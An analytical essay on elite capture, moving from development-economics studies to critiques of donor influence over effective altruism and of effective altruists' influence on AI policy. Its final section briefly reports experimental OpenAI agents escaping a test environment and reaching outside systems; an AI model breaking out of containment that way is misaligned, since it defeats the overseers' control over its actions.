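# Elite capture in critiques of effective altruism and longtermism

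## What does "elite capture" mean, and where does the idea come from?

Elite capture happens when a few well-placed people use resources or institutions that could serve many people for their own narrower ends. The idea comes from the study of developing countries, where economists use the term when aid and welfare benefits go to village leaders or ruling politicians instead of the poor. Since 2020 the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò has applied it to political movements. Critics of effective altruism and of the AI safety movement now make the same kind of charge, though few use the phrase.

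Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most with a given amount of money or time. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, many of whom have past or present ties to EA. Both movements have received money from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of its funds.

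Critics accuse wealthy donors of capturing effective altruism (EA), effective altruists of gaining undue control over AI policy, and AI companies of capturing the AI safety movement. EA is the victim in the first charge and the culprit in the second, so evidence for one charge does little to support the others.

Elite capture is broader than embezzlement or regulatory capture. Embezzlement is theft by someone who holds money in trust. Economists often count it as a form of elite capture, but capture can also be legal. For example, a committee that puts a new well beside its chairman's fields may break no law. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry or group it should oversee rather than the public. Elites can also capture organisations that regulate nobody, such as charities and protest movements.

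### Villages, capitals and campaign money

Governments deciding who should hand out benefits face a trade-off. Villagers know better than a ministry which of their neighbours are poor, but a few families can control a village more easily than a country. This worry about local control goes back at least to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, and Americans raised it again in the civil rights years when they argued for federal protection of minorities. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee (2000) noted that economists had done little to test whether local governments are easier to capture, and built a model to find out when they are.

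In the model, two parties compete in districts of poor, middle-income and rich voters. Some voters follow policy, and vote partly for whichever party would leave them better off. Campaign spending sways the rest. The poor are the least likely to follow policy. Only the rich have a lobby, which offers the parties campaign money in return for friendlier platforms. A party that wants to win then chooses the policy that maximises

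βₚαₚUₚ + βₘαₘUₘ + βᵣ(αᵣ + ℓχG)Uᵣ

where the subscripts stand for poor, middle and rich. U is a class's welfare under the policy, β its share of the population and α the fraction of its members who follow policy. The extra term for the rich multiplies three things: ℓ, the fraction of rich people who pay into the lobby; χ, the power of campaign money to win votes, which grows with the number of uninformed voters; and G, the party's chance of winning. If every voter follows policy, each α equals 1, χ falls to zero and everybody counts equally. If 90% of the rich follow policy and only 30% of the poor do, a rich voter weighs three times as much as a poor one before the lobby has spent anything.

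In this model, local and national governments are equally easy to capture when districts are alike, voters know as much about local politics as about national politics, and the rich organise equally well at both levels. If those assumptions don't hold, either level can be easier to capture. National media coverage may leave voters better informed about national politics than about local politics, which makes local government easier to capture. But local races may be harder to predict than national ones, which gives lobbies less reason to fund the front-runner and makes local government harder to capture.

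Inequality matters most for the design of aid. Unequal districts have more uninformed voters, so campaign money sways more votes there, and parties in a national election can move their spending to those districts. National policy then favors the rich to a degree between that of the least and most captured local governments. Under these conditions, giving power to local governments raises capture in highly unequal districts and lowers it in fairly equal ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that no general rule would suffice and that researchers would have to measure capture place by place.

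### What capture costs

*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages during the 2011 expansion of a cash programme for very poor families. In half the villages, officials chose recipients with the usual test, which estimates a household's poverty from its assets and family make-up. In the other half, a meeting ranked households by poverty, and the ranking determined who got the money. The researchers also varied who attended. In some of these villages the hamlet head invited only five to eight local leaders, while in others the whole community could attend and monitor the leaders.

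The economists counted a household as elite if at least two neighbours named it as a leader's household or as related to one. They compared elite and ordinary households at the same level of consumption. They found no capture in the experiment, even where leaders met without the rest of the village.

Alatas and colleagues did find capture in their survey of three older programmes. Holders of formal office and their relatives were about 8 percentage points more likely than equally well-off neighbours to have free health insurance, 5 points more likely to have received an earlier cash transfer and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to benefit. Alatas and colleagues suggest that the experiment's results may have differed because of how many people each programme covered. The new cash programme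 went to about 12% of households and the health insurance to 42%, and a village official can more easily pass for someone of average means than for someone destitute. The 2013 working-paper version of *Does Elite Capture Matter?* reports that officials gained when benefits were handed out, not when the lists were drawn up.

Capture makes the programme's targeting only slightly worse, even in the worst case, health insurance, where elites have an 8-point advantage. Among 100 households, 15 of them elite, that advantage diverts about 1.2 benefits (15 × 0.08) out of some 42. The people who receive these diverted benefits are on average only 9% richer than everyone else, so the average beneficiary is about 0.3% richer than the average beneficiary would be without capture (0.15 × 0.08/0.42 × 0.09).

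Alatas and colleagues also ran a fuller simulation, using a welfare measure that gives much more weight to gains for the poor. A programme scored zero if nobody received its benefits and 100 if they went to exactly the poorest households. Ending capture by formal elites would have added an average of about half a point across four programmes, while carrying out the poverty test properly for every household would have added between 7 and 17 points. They concluded that governments in this position should worry less about village heads and more about bad data.

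So a critic can prove that capture exists without showing that it does much harm. But the Indonesian result depends partly on the elite being barely richer than their neighbours. If the leaders had been so rich that free insurance was worth nothing to them, the loss would have been closer to the full 1.2 benefits in 42, or about 3%.

In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) compared World Bank payments to the 22 most aid-dependent countries with those countries' foreign bank deposits between 1990 and 2010. When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its deposits in secretive havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by 3.4% in the same quarter. Its deposits in countries such as Germany and France did not change. Haven deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the rise was worth about 0.075% of GDP, or 7.5% of the aid.

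The 7.5% estimate does not apply to foreign aid in general. When the economists widened the sample to 46 countries, the estimate fell to about 4% and they could no longer rule out zero. In the seven most aid-dependent countries, it was about 15%. The economists could not see who owned the accounts. They infer that the owners belonged to the elite, since hardly anyone else in a poor country banks offshore, and they consider diversion by rulers and their associates the most likely explanation. The possibility that local contractors were moving their earnings abroad fits the data less well, because the flows were smaller where local firms did more of the work. The 7.5% estimate also leaves out money that people spent at home or hid behind shell companies, so it may be too low for the countries it covers.

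The two studies are compatible. When an insurance card in Java goes to the wrong household, it still insures somebody of modest means. Aid money that ends up in Zurich does nothing for the people it should have reached, so in that case the leakage rate is close to the actual loss.

### Shutting elites out, or bringing them in

Development workers have tried two opposite remedies to elite capture, and Wong (2010), in *Elite Capture or Capture Elites?*, studied a project of each kind. The "counter-elite" approach keeps elites out of decisions. In a fishing community in southern Bangladesh, the designers of a shared solar-power scheme excluded the *sardars*, local bosses who owned most of the fishing equipment. The sardars retaliated by undermining the scheme's micro-credit system. The villagers, who depended on them for a living, then invited them back as "advisers".

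The "co-opt-elite" approach brings elites into a project in the hope of using their contacts and know-how. For example, organisers of a water project in northern Ghana put chiefs and religious leaders on the water committee. This risked giving the leaders more legitimacy, and the committee later adopted policies that could make poor people poorer. Wong recommends mixing the two approaches and, above all, finding the poor other sources of income, so that they depend less on their patrons and can disagree with them. Philanthropists have a related remedy in participatory funding, which lets the people affected by a philanthropy's work help decide how it spends its money. It can have the same problem if those people depend on the funder.

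Wong also cites Dasgupta and Beard's distinction between elite *control* and elite *capture*. In some villages, leaders ran everything and the benefits still reached the people who deserved them. Proving capture therefore requires looking at where the benefits went as well as who was in control.

### From aid money to political movements

Táíwò took the idea from economics and applied it to identity politics in *Identity Politics and Elite Capture* (2020), an essay first published in *Boston Review*. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminist socialists in Boston, had popularised the term "identity politics" in a 1977 manifesto. Other organisations had pushed the group's members' concerns aside, and they wanted to set their own agenda, in coalition with other people. Táíwò argued that by 2020 politicians and professionals were using the same language for purposes such as winning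 elections. He thought this happens to nearly everything in an unequal society, so he did not blame identity politics for it.

In his book *Elite Capture* (2022), he defines the term much as the start of this section does. He follows the political scientist Jo Freeman in defining an elite as a small group with power over a larger group to which it belongs, usually without answering to it. A person is elite only in a particular setting and in relation to particular others, sometimes just because they are the only member of a group at a meeting.

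One of Táíwò's main examples comes from the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier, whose *Black Bourgeoisie* (1957) attacked the idea of a separate Black economy in the United States. The 115 people at the founding meeting of the National Negro Business League in 1900 were together worth less than $1 million, so the plan could never have worked for Black Americans as a whole. Frazier thought the idea survived because it suited business owners who hoped for a protected market. Táíwò thinks Frazier overstated the case against the Black middle class, but he keeps the pattern Frazier described, in which a group's leaders present the part of its cause that benefits them as the cause of the whole group.

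Táíwò writes in the book that elite capture "is not a conspiracy" but a pattern in how whole social systems behave. In an interview with Matene Toure, he used himself as an example. As a graduate student, he would have listed his course syllabuses among the pressing problems of racism, ahead of prisons or immigration law, because he dealt with syllabuses himself. He meant no harm, but he was still pulling the conversation toward the worries of graduate students. A movement's agenda drifts in the same way toward what matters to its most advantaged members. Táíwò told Toure that nonprofits and philanthropy are good places to look for this, because companies openly aim to make money, while it is harder to see who benefits from a foundation. Later in 2022, he discussed effective altruism in an article with Joshua Stein.

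His other 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, criticises the way well-meaning people often try to correct for privilege, by deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. He thinks this makes things worse, because the people in the room got there through schools, visas and jobs that filtered out most of the group they now speak for. A journalist once offered Táíwò a story because he is Black and she was not, although neither had lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood it concerned. He remarks that if he had grown up in one, they would probably never have been on the phone.

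Táíwò prefers what he calls a constructive approach, which means building institutions that include the people existing ones leave out. His example is Flint, Michigan, where state officials insisted that lead-contaminated tap water was safe. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the officials wrong. The campaign later pushed the state into a $600 million settlement. Táíwò does not call that a full victory, but it achieved more than asking a spokesperson to describe the experience of drinking contaminated water would have.

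### Two objections

Táíwò assumes that identity politics did not originally belong to elites. John-Baptiste Oduor's Jacobin review, *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?*, raises the possibility that it belonged to them all along. *"Uncaptured" Identity Politics is No Substitute for a Politics of Class*, published in Damage, makes a similar point by comparing Táíwò to libertarians who blame every failing of capitalism on "crony capitalism", as though a pure version would have turned out well.

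Táíwò replied to Oduor in their exchange *Is It Worth It?* (2022), but mostly on other matters. He denied that the book blames bad choices by individuals, and he argued that socialists must talk to the millions of people who march about race or abortion, even if socialists dislike the vocabulary. His best evidence on the question of origins is the history in his *Boston Review* essay, which shows that the Combahee women wanted something quite different from what later politicians made of their term. Oduor's objection still stands in one respect, because that history does not show what identity politics would have become if elites had left it alone.

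Oduor also objected that Táíwò moves too freely between Guinea-Bissau and American activist circles, when power works differently in each. He asked whether most voters might see Táíwò's own programme for global climate justice, which would need a class of planners and officials, as elite capture. That is a fair question for anyone who makes the charge, because people rarely call those running a project an elite when they think it is going well.

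The philosopher Mitchell-Yellin makes nearly the opposite objection. In *Power to the People*, his review of the book in The Raven, he accepts that elite capture is real but says that Táíwò leaves people out of it. Táíwò writes of "the rooms history has built for us", and Mitchell-Yellin argues that reformers who don't know who built them and why will struggle to find anyone able to rebuild them. He adds that incentives work only through what people believe about them. For example, a merchant may praise the naked emperor's clothes without believing in them, because he believes it is safer not to tell the truth.

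Táíwò told Oduor that whatever pressure people get from their bosses, they can still vote for a union or join the protest outside. So he does leave room for individual choice in resisting capture. He says less about the choices that cause it, and Mitchell-Yellin has a point there. A critic who grants that nobody conspired can still be expected to say which decisions, by which people, moved the money or the agenda.

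### What a charge of capture has to show

Anyone who says that an elite has captured a movement owes answers to four questions.

1. **What is the project, and whom should it serve?** Capture means a departure from the interests of the intended beneficiaries. For Indonesian health insurance those are the poor. For a movement that sets out to do the most good they could be poor people today, animals or people not yet born, and a critic has to say which.

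2. **Who is the elite?** The answer has to name a smaller group and the larger one over which it holds power. A researcher on a charity's payroll may have little say beside the donor who funds the charity, and a great deal beside the people it tries to help.

3. **By what mechanism does the elite steer?** Officials in Indonesia gained when the benefits were handed out, and the remedy for that differs from the remedy for a biased list. In a movement the mechanism might be grants, jobs, or the choice of who gets into the room.

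4. **What would have happened otherwise?** Alatas and colleagues could answer this with a number, because they could estimate who would have received each benefit if leaders had no advantage. Critics of a social movement have no such comparison ready-made. They need at least a reason to think that, without the elite's influence, the money or attention would have gone somewhere better for the people it should serve, and not simply have failed to appear.

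## Have wealthy donors captured effective altruism's giving?

In November 2022, days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, Táíwò and the ethicist Joshua Stein wrote in the Guardian article *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that EA "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture by the rich".

Táíwò and Stein start from the power donors have over charities because they can stop giving. EA was supposed to limit that power, because a charity that has to show how much good it does per dollar can't simply do what pleases its patron. They credit the movement with real improvements, such as its support for cash transfers to poor people, but think two of its ideas restored donors' power. Longtermism lets technology billionaires fund pet projects and present them as rigorous concern for humanity. "Earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate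 more, gives rich people a reason to keep getting richer. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the exchange Binance, planned to give away 99% of a $33 billion fortune before he died, but said that keeping it for now would leave him more to donate. Táíwò and Stein conclude that a movement that courts such donors will end up with an agenda close to the donors' own.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had earned to give. As a student he met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of EA, who told him he could do more good in finance than at a charity. He started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 and FTX a year later. His fortune peaked above $25 billion, according to *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023), and $16.5 billion from FTX sources was supposed to go to EA causes. His Future Fund, which MacAskill advised,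 planned to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year on humanity's long-term prospects. But Bankman-Fried had secretly used customers' money to cover his own trades. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence (Wenar, 2024, *Deaths of EA*).

The FTX fraud is weak evidence that wealthy donors have captured EA's giving. Its victims were FTX's customers and investors, whom EA had never set out to help, and most of the promised billions never reached any charity. Táíwò and Stein instead cite Open Philanthropy, which had real money to give, as evidence that donors skew EA's priorities.

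### Was AI getting more than malaria?

In 2021, they write, Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020.

This comparison is between a whole cause, AI, and a single charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Open Philanthropy gives much of its global health money through GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In the 2020 round, Open Philanthropy gave $6.7 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, one of nine top charities it funded. The following year its co-chief executive, Berger (2021), announced in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that it was tripling its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $300 million. That included $27 million for a different charity,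 Malaria Consortium, to distribute nets in two Nigerian states. According to provisional figures in a GiveWell document, the amount spent was about $280 million, or three and a half times the AI grants. Táíwò and Stein themselves say that AI came second among Open Philanthropy's causes, but they don't say what came first.

It is also unclear whether the $80 million would otherwise have bought nets. GiveWell had planned to hold back about $110 million in 2021 because it expected to find much better uses for the money later. It ended up spending most of this, but it was not worried about a shortage of donations that year.

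Later funding decisions give the critics a better case. Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give GiveWell's charities $500 million in 2022 but settled on $350 million, according to Berger and Favaloro's *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (2022). By December 2025, its commitment for the coming year was down to $175 million. Its AI safety grants had grown to $400 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of funders. The foundation directed over $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants for global health and wellbeing came to a little over $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). That figure includes grants for farm animals and is about the same as the total for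 AI safety.

Funding for both global health and AI safety jumped in 2026. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a "one-off surge", and the funder bulletin lists an expected $1 billion for AI safety. GiveWell (2026) reports that malaria was the largest area of its grantmaking over the previous year.

A growing AI budget is consistent with capture by technology billionaires, but also with a foundation having worried about AI early and then watched the technology improve. Carmichael noted in 2023 that the United Nations and the G7 had taken up AI safety, which many people had once treated as science fiction. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of the money for both causes, and while Moskovitz's career in software might explain the AI grants, it would not explain a billion dollars for GiveWell's charities.

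### How donors could steer

Táíwò and Stein emphasise the threat that donors will withdraw their funding. Open Philanthropy has left fields it used to fund. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reports that it turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation with $50 million in starting funds, and made final grants to American groups working on macroeconomic policy. The foundation had moved toward comparing all its causes by their expected returns, and nothing in its account suggests that it was punishing a disobedient grantee. It even gave up some control over GiveWell's grants by promising to defer more to GiveWell's choices and reviewing them yearly instead of grant by grant. But GiveWell still could not count on the $500 million, and a grantee in that position knows that the funder decides, even if nobody has threatened it.

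Donors can also get their way by funding people who already agree with them, and there is more evidence for this. According to Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the Future Fund committed $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. Open Philanthropy offered money to student organisers, to young people who wanted to improve the long-term future and to academics designing courses about it. Even if such grants change nobody's mind, they change the field over ten years, because they make it easier for a longtermist to stay in it than for someone who would rather study land reform.

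The philosopher Alice Crary had described something similar among animal charities. Crary (2021) wrote in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* that EA's charity raters act as "king-makers", and that groups that score badly lose money or change their missions to score better. Of the nine groups that Animal Charity Evaluators rated most highly in 2019, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator favored farmed animals because 3,400 of them die for every dog or cat put down in a shelter. It favored better conditions because it trusted estimates of short-term welfare gains more than estimates of what a campaign against the whole system might achieve. The elite in this example are the raters, who may be much less rich than the donors who listen to them.

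Self-censorship is the hardest of these mechanisms to detect. Two months before FTX failed, a critic using the name Sven Rone warned that EA was "incentivized to please SBF, to adopt his views and beliefs", in a passage Carmichael quotes. Rone also correctly predicted that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would damage the whole movement. It is less certain that people were keeping quiet. Crary says that animal advocates often muted their objections for fear of alienating funders, but she gives no examples. Carmichael cites reports that several people had warned MacAskill and other leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct from 2018 onward. The leaders may have ignored the warnings because they wanted the money, or they may have misjudged him, as many investors did. Rone may have used a pseudonym for fear of the consequences, but people use pseudonyms online for many reasons, and EA's own web forum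 has plenty of attacks on its leaders and funders.

Effective altruists who discussed the Guardian article disagreed about this. One thought that nearly all of Moskovitz's money had gone where it would do the most good, and that Bankman-Fried had wasted most of his political spending but little else. Another thought that an organisation living on one billionaire's money could never be fully independent, even if the billionaire asked for nothing, because everyone would know the money could stop.

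Some defenders of EA say critics should show that the movement's priorities are wrong before accusing it of bias. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims that donors have corrupted a particular decision, but it asks too much of someone who only wants better safeguards. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, whether or not anyone can prove that the shares would change the verdict.

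### Whose ideas were they?

EA's main causes predate its large donors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his paper on "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, in 2002. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left an investment firm to start GiveWell in 2007. The philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, which asks members to donate a tenth of their income, in 2009. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation became GiveWell's partner only in 2012. That same year, MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried on his career and recruited him to EA.

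But donors could still use their money to make some of EA's 2012 ideas much more prominent than others. To show that this was capture, a critic would need to point to a cause that was at least as good by EA's own standards and stayed small because no billionaire favored it. Some critics inside the movement, quoted by Carmichael, suggest climate change. They say that effective altruists dismiss it because the problem is messy and political and does most harm to poor people in the global South. Ord ranks it below AI because he thinks it is less likely to cause extinction directly. Crary replies that Ord also expects climate change to cause political instability, which could make other disasters more likely, so his argument doesn't clearly justify the lower ranking. That makes climate change a plausible example, but nobody has shown that donors' preferences kept it small.

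Táíwò's account of capture does not require bad faith, as his example of the syllabuses shows. It could therefore apply to a donor who sincerely believes AI could kill everyone, though it may seem odd to call preventing that a narrow aim. The insiders Carmichael quotes make a similar point when they say that AI interests billionaires who got rich from computing, and that extinction is one of the few disasters that could hurt them.

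The comparison with syllabuses is limited because a better syllabus mostly helps students, while preventing extinction would help everyone alive, including the people who need bed nets. If the danger is real and the grants reduce it, the donor's aim isn't narrow. A critic therefore has to argue that the danger is small, that the grants don't work or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Táíwò and Stein spend little time on these arguments. They dismiss comparisons between public health today and a future universe of billions of digital people. But many longtermists fund AI safety because they expect trouble soon, and the case for those grants doesn't depend on digital people.

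In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, the political philosopher Schliesser (2024) is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but he says the wider movement seems "captured intellectually" by the economic interests of billionaires and of people with doctorates who need research jobs. The second group deserves more attention than it usually gets, because when Moskovitz funds a research institute, he becomes poorer while its staff receive salaries.

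Schliesser was replying to Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who had complained that critics of EA rarely offer a workable alternative for people in extreme poverty. That complaint doesn't apply to Táíwò and Stein, who want more money for malaria nets. It matters more for critics who reject EA's aid altogether. Schliesser responds with the example of South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth within a generation without much help from foreign charity. He would like reformers to promote better institutions and freer trade. But he doesn't explain how someone deciding now where to give $5,000 could help another country grow rich as South Korea did.

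### Objections that do not depend on capture

Donor power might be wrong even if donors always used it well. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt imagines a billionaire who offers you a much better life if you become his slave. The billionaire has a good reputation and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because he thinks a right that depends on somebody's goodwill is only a privilege. He applies this "republican" idea of freedom, on which being subject to unchecked power is itself a harm, to large-scale philanthropy. His objection would hold even if every grant had gone to the right place, or if capture had done as little harm as it did in Indonesia.

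The analogy with slavery is too strong for most aid, because a village can turn down bed nets and be no worse off than before, whereas a slave cannot leave. Blunt's argument works better when a charity has taken over a job from the state. Lechterman (2020) argues in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* that foreign-funded health services can reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own and draw skilled staff away from public agencies. If the donor then leaves, people may be worse off than if it had never come. Lechterman points out that GiveWell admitted in its 2016 review of the Against Malaria Foundation that it had little sense of how serious this problem was.

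Crary's objection to EA gives another reason to doubt the word "capture". In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she argues that longtermists take the political and economic order for granted, and that this habit is in the movement's "philosophical DNA". Effective altruists try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view, which she thinks makes them unable to recognise injustices that can only be understood historically. So they recommend things that the present economy can easily accommodate, and people who got rich in that economy are happy to pay. On this account donors never had to steer the movement and there was nothing to capture, which is what Oduor suspected of identity politics too.

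Crary is more convincing about why rich people like effective altruism than about why its spending changed. Funding bed nets leaves the economic system unchanged, as does funding AI research, so her theory can't explain a shift from one to the other.

The philosopher Brian Berkey has replied to an earlier form of this "institutional critique". According to Crary, he and other defenders accept that some EA programmes rely too much on easily measured results, but say that EA's principles allow any political reform that would do enough good. Open Philanthropy's record partly supports them, since it has funded work on criminal justice, immigration and land use. But Karnofsky and Berger wrote that they had never had a clear theory of how to win support for much higher immigration, and had therefore spent less on it. Even if EA's principles allow political work, donors may seldom fund it if nobody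 can estimate its chance of success.

Lechterman doubts that EA's methods would work well in politics. He also warns that rich donors could drown out poorer people if they spent more on political advocacy. Critics who ask EA to stop treating symptoms and fund political change may therefore be asking its donors to take more power than they have now.

### Would participatory funding help?

Táíwò and Stein favour participatory funding and say EA has largely ignored proposals for it. Some came from within the movement. Blunt describes Carla Zoe Cremer's plan for more democracy inside EA organisations, protection for whistle-blowers, and checks and balances. Protecting whistle-blowers would directly address self-censorship, regardless of who controlled the grants.

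GiveWell already consults the people it tries to help when it compares saving a life with raising an income, drawing on a 2019 survey of people in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. But it does not let local people run projects, because it fears elite capture. Carmichael quotes its concern that those "who least need help will be best positioned" to make the decisions.

The fear of elite capture is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ruling out participation everywhere. The *sardars* in Bangladesh regained their influence because villagers depended on them, while village leaders in the Indonesian experiment did not capture the cash programme. A funder could try participation where people can safely disagree with their leaders, and check afterwards who received the money.

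Letting beneficiaries decide on grants is harder for longtermist causes, because future people can't sit on a committee. Grants for farm animals have the same problem. Somebody has to choose who will speak for these groups, and if the donor chooses, they may pick people who already share their views.

Even with a well-chosen panel, the donor could still cut next year's budget. Participatory funding would end the threat of withdrawal only if the donor gave the money away permanently, for instance as an endowment controlled by the panel.

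## Has effective altruism gained undue control over AI policy?

Critics of effective altruism's influence on AI policy treat the movement as the elite. They think governments should work for the whole public, and that effective altruists have steered officials toward the dangers effective altruists care about. Paying for the experts whom a senator's staff consult may be enough to do this, without bribing the senator.

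### From a grant to a senator's office

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk who was once involved in EA, described a route to policy influence in Jones and Klemperer's interview *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy* (2022). A funder starts a think tank or university centre, the centre writes briefings for officials, and its staff then take government jobs. His main example was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy launched with a $55 million grant. Kemp said it published little peer-reviewed research and many of its people had gone directly to the Pentagon and the White House. He worried most about a slower route, in which the movement recruits students at elite universities and steers them toward public office.

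Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (2023) reported that Labour for the Long Term, a new British group, gave Wes Streeting, then the shadow health secretary, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group told Novara that it did not align itself with longtermism or EA.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows, most of them with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find posts for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND. Its stated aim, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, is to help policymakers keep up with new technology. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $2.9 million in seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

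In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, called the foundation's influence covert and pointed to its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon, the organisation behind the fellowship, was separate from the foundation. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. The New American, a conservative magazine, reported that he denied Open Philanthropy had a say in selecting, training or placing fellows.

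"Covert" goes too far, because Horizon had announced publicly that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the law allows it to pay people who work in the federal government. But Levine's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Horizon's founders began as consultants to Open Philanthropy and got their first money from it, so they know what it cares about, and Open Philanthropy had less need to pick the fellows itself after it decided to fund Horizon.

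We cannot tell what the fellows changed from who paid them and where they worked. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, suggested that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, which would favor the few large companies able to meet the requirements. Congress has not passed such a law.

### The charge from the left

Kemp called EA "by-and-large a form of long-range regulatory capture", meaning that billionaires fund the academics whose ideas suit them and then pay to bring those ideas into public institutions. "Elite capture" describes this accusation better, since no government office regulates philosophers. Kemp also said that EA may have done more good than harm overall, and that he uses GiveWell himself.

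The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a related charge in a 2022 Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She criticised EA's influence on what AI researchers study and argued that it feeds a race to build harmful systems. If she is right, EA starts to shape policy well before anyone briefs an official, because the research agenda affects which experts are available to consult.

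In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, argued that a narrow agenda can pass for a general one. Almost everybody agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy aimed at preventing it looks neutral. But if an official multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by trillions of future lives, the result outweighs any harm that AI does now. This calculation neglects rights and dignity most, because nobody can quantify them. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, call this an "illusion of neutrality". They would rather have governments assess how AI systems affect people's rights, and give affected communities more say.

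That is a good objection to anyone who reasons this way, but Müller and Spielkamp don't show that officials do.

Müller and Spielkamp's best evidence of influence is that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums in 2023. Müller and Spielkamp say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. It does show access, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he would probably have been a leading voice on AI without Katz. To show more than access, they would need to name something Katz changed in the forums' agenda or conclusions.

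### The charge from the right

In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about the risks of advanced AI, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that his under secretary, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), although Amodei distances himself from effective altruism.

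Most of this criticism is name-calling, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, made an argument about capture. He said organisations linked to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and could handicap the United States against its competitors. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the administration mainly fears falling behind China. Trump said the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

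In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, Wang (2026) tries to show that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Wang's account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican who had both received donations from Anthropic introduced AI safety bills in the House. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development.

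Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and Wang traces their links to EA. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on EA's web forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. Its other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so his time there is weak evidence of a plot to slow it down.

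These links help explain who could organise a letter within a week. They don't show that anyone planned the campaign in advance, and the agents' escape is a simpler explanation for the timing. Hedley's old forum posts also can't explain why 1,300 people signed.

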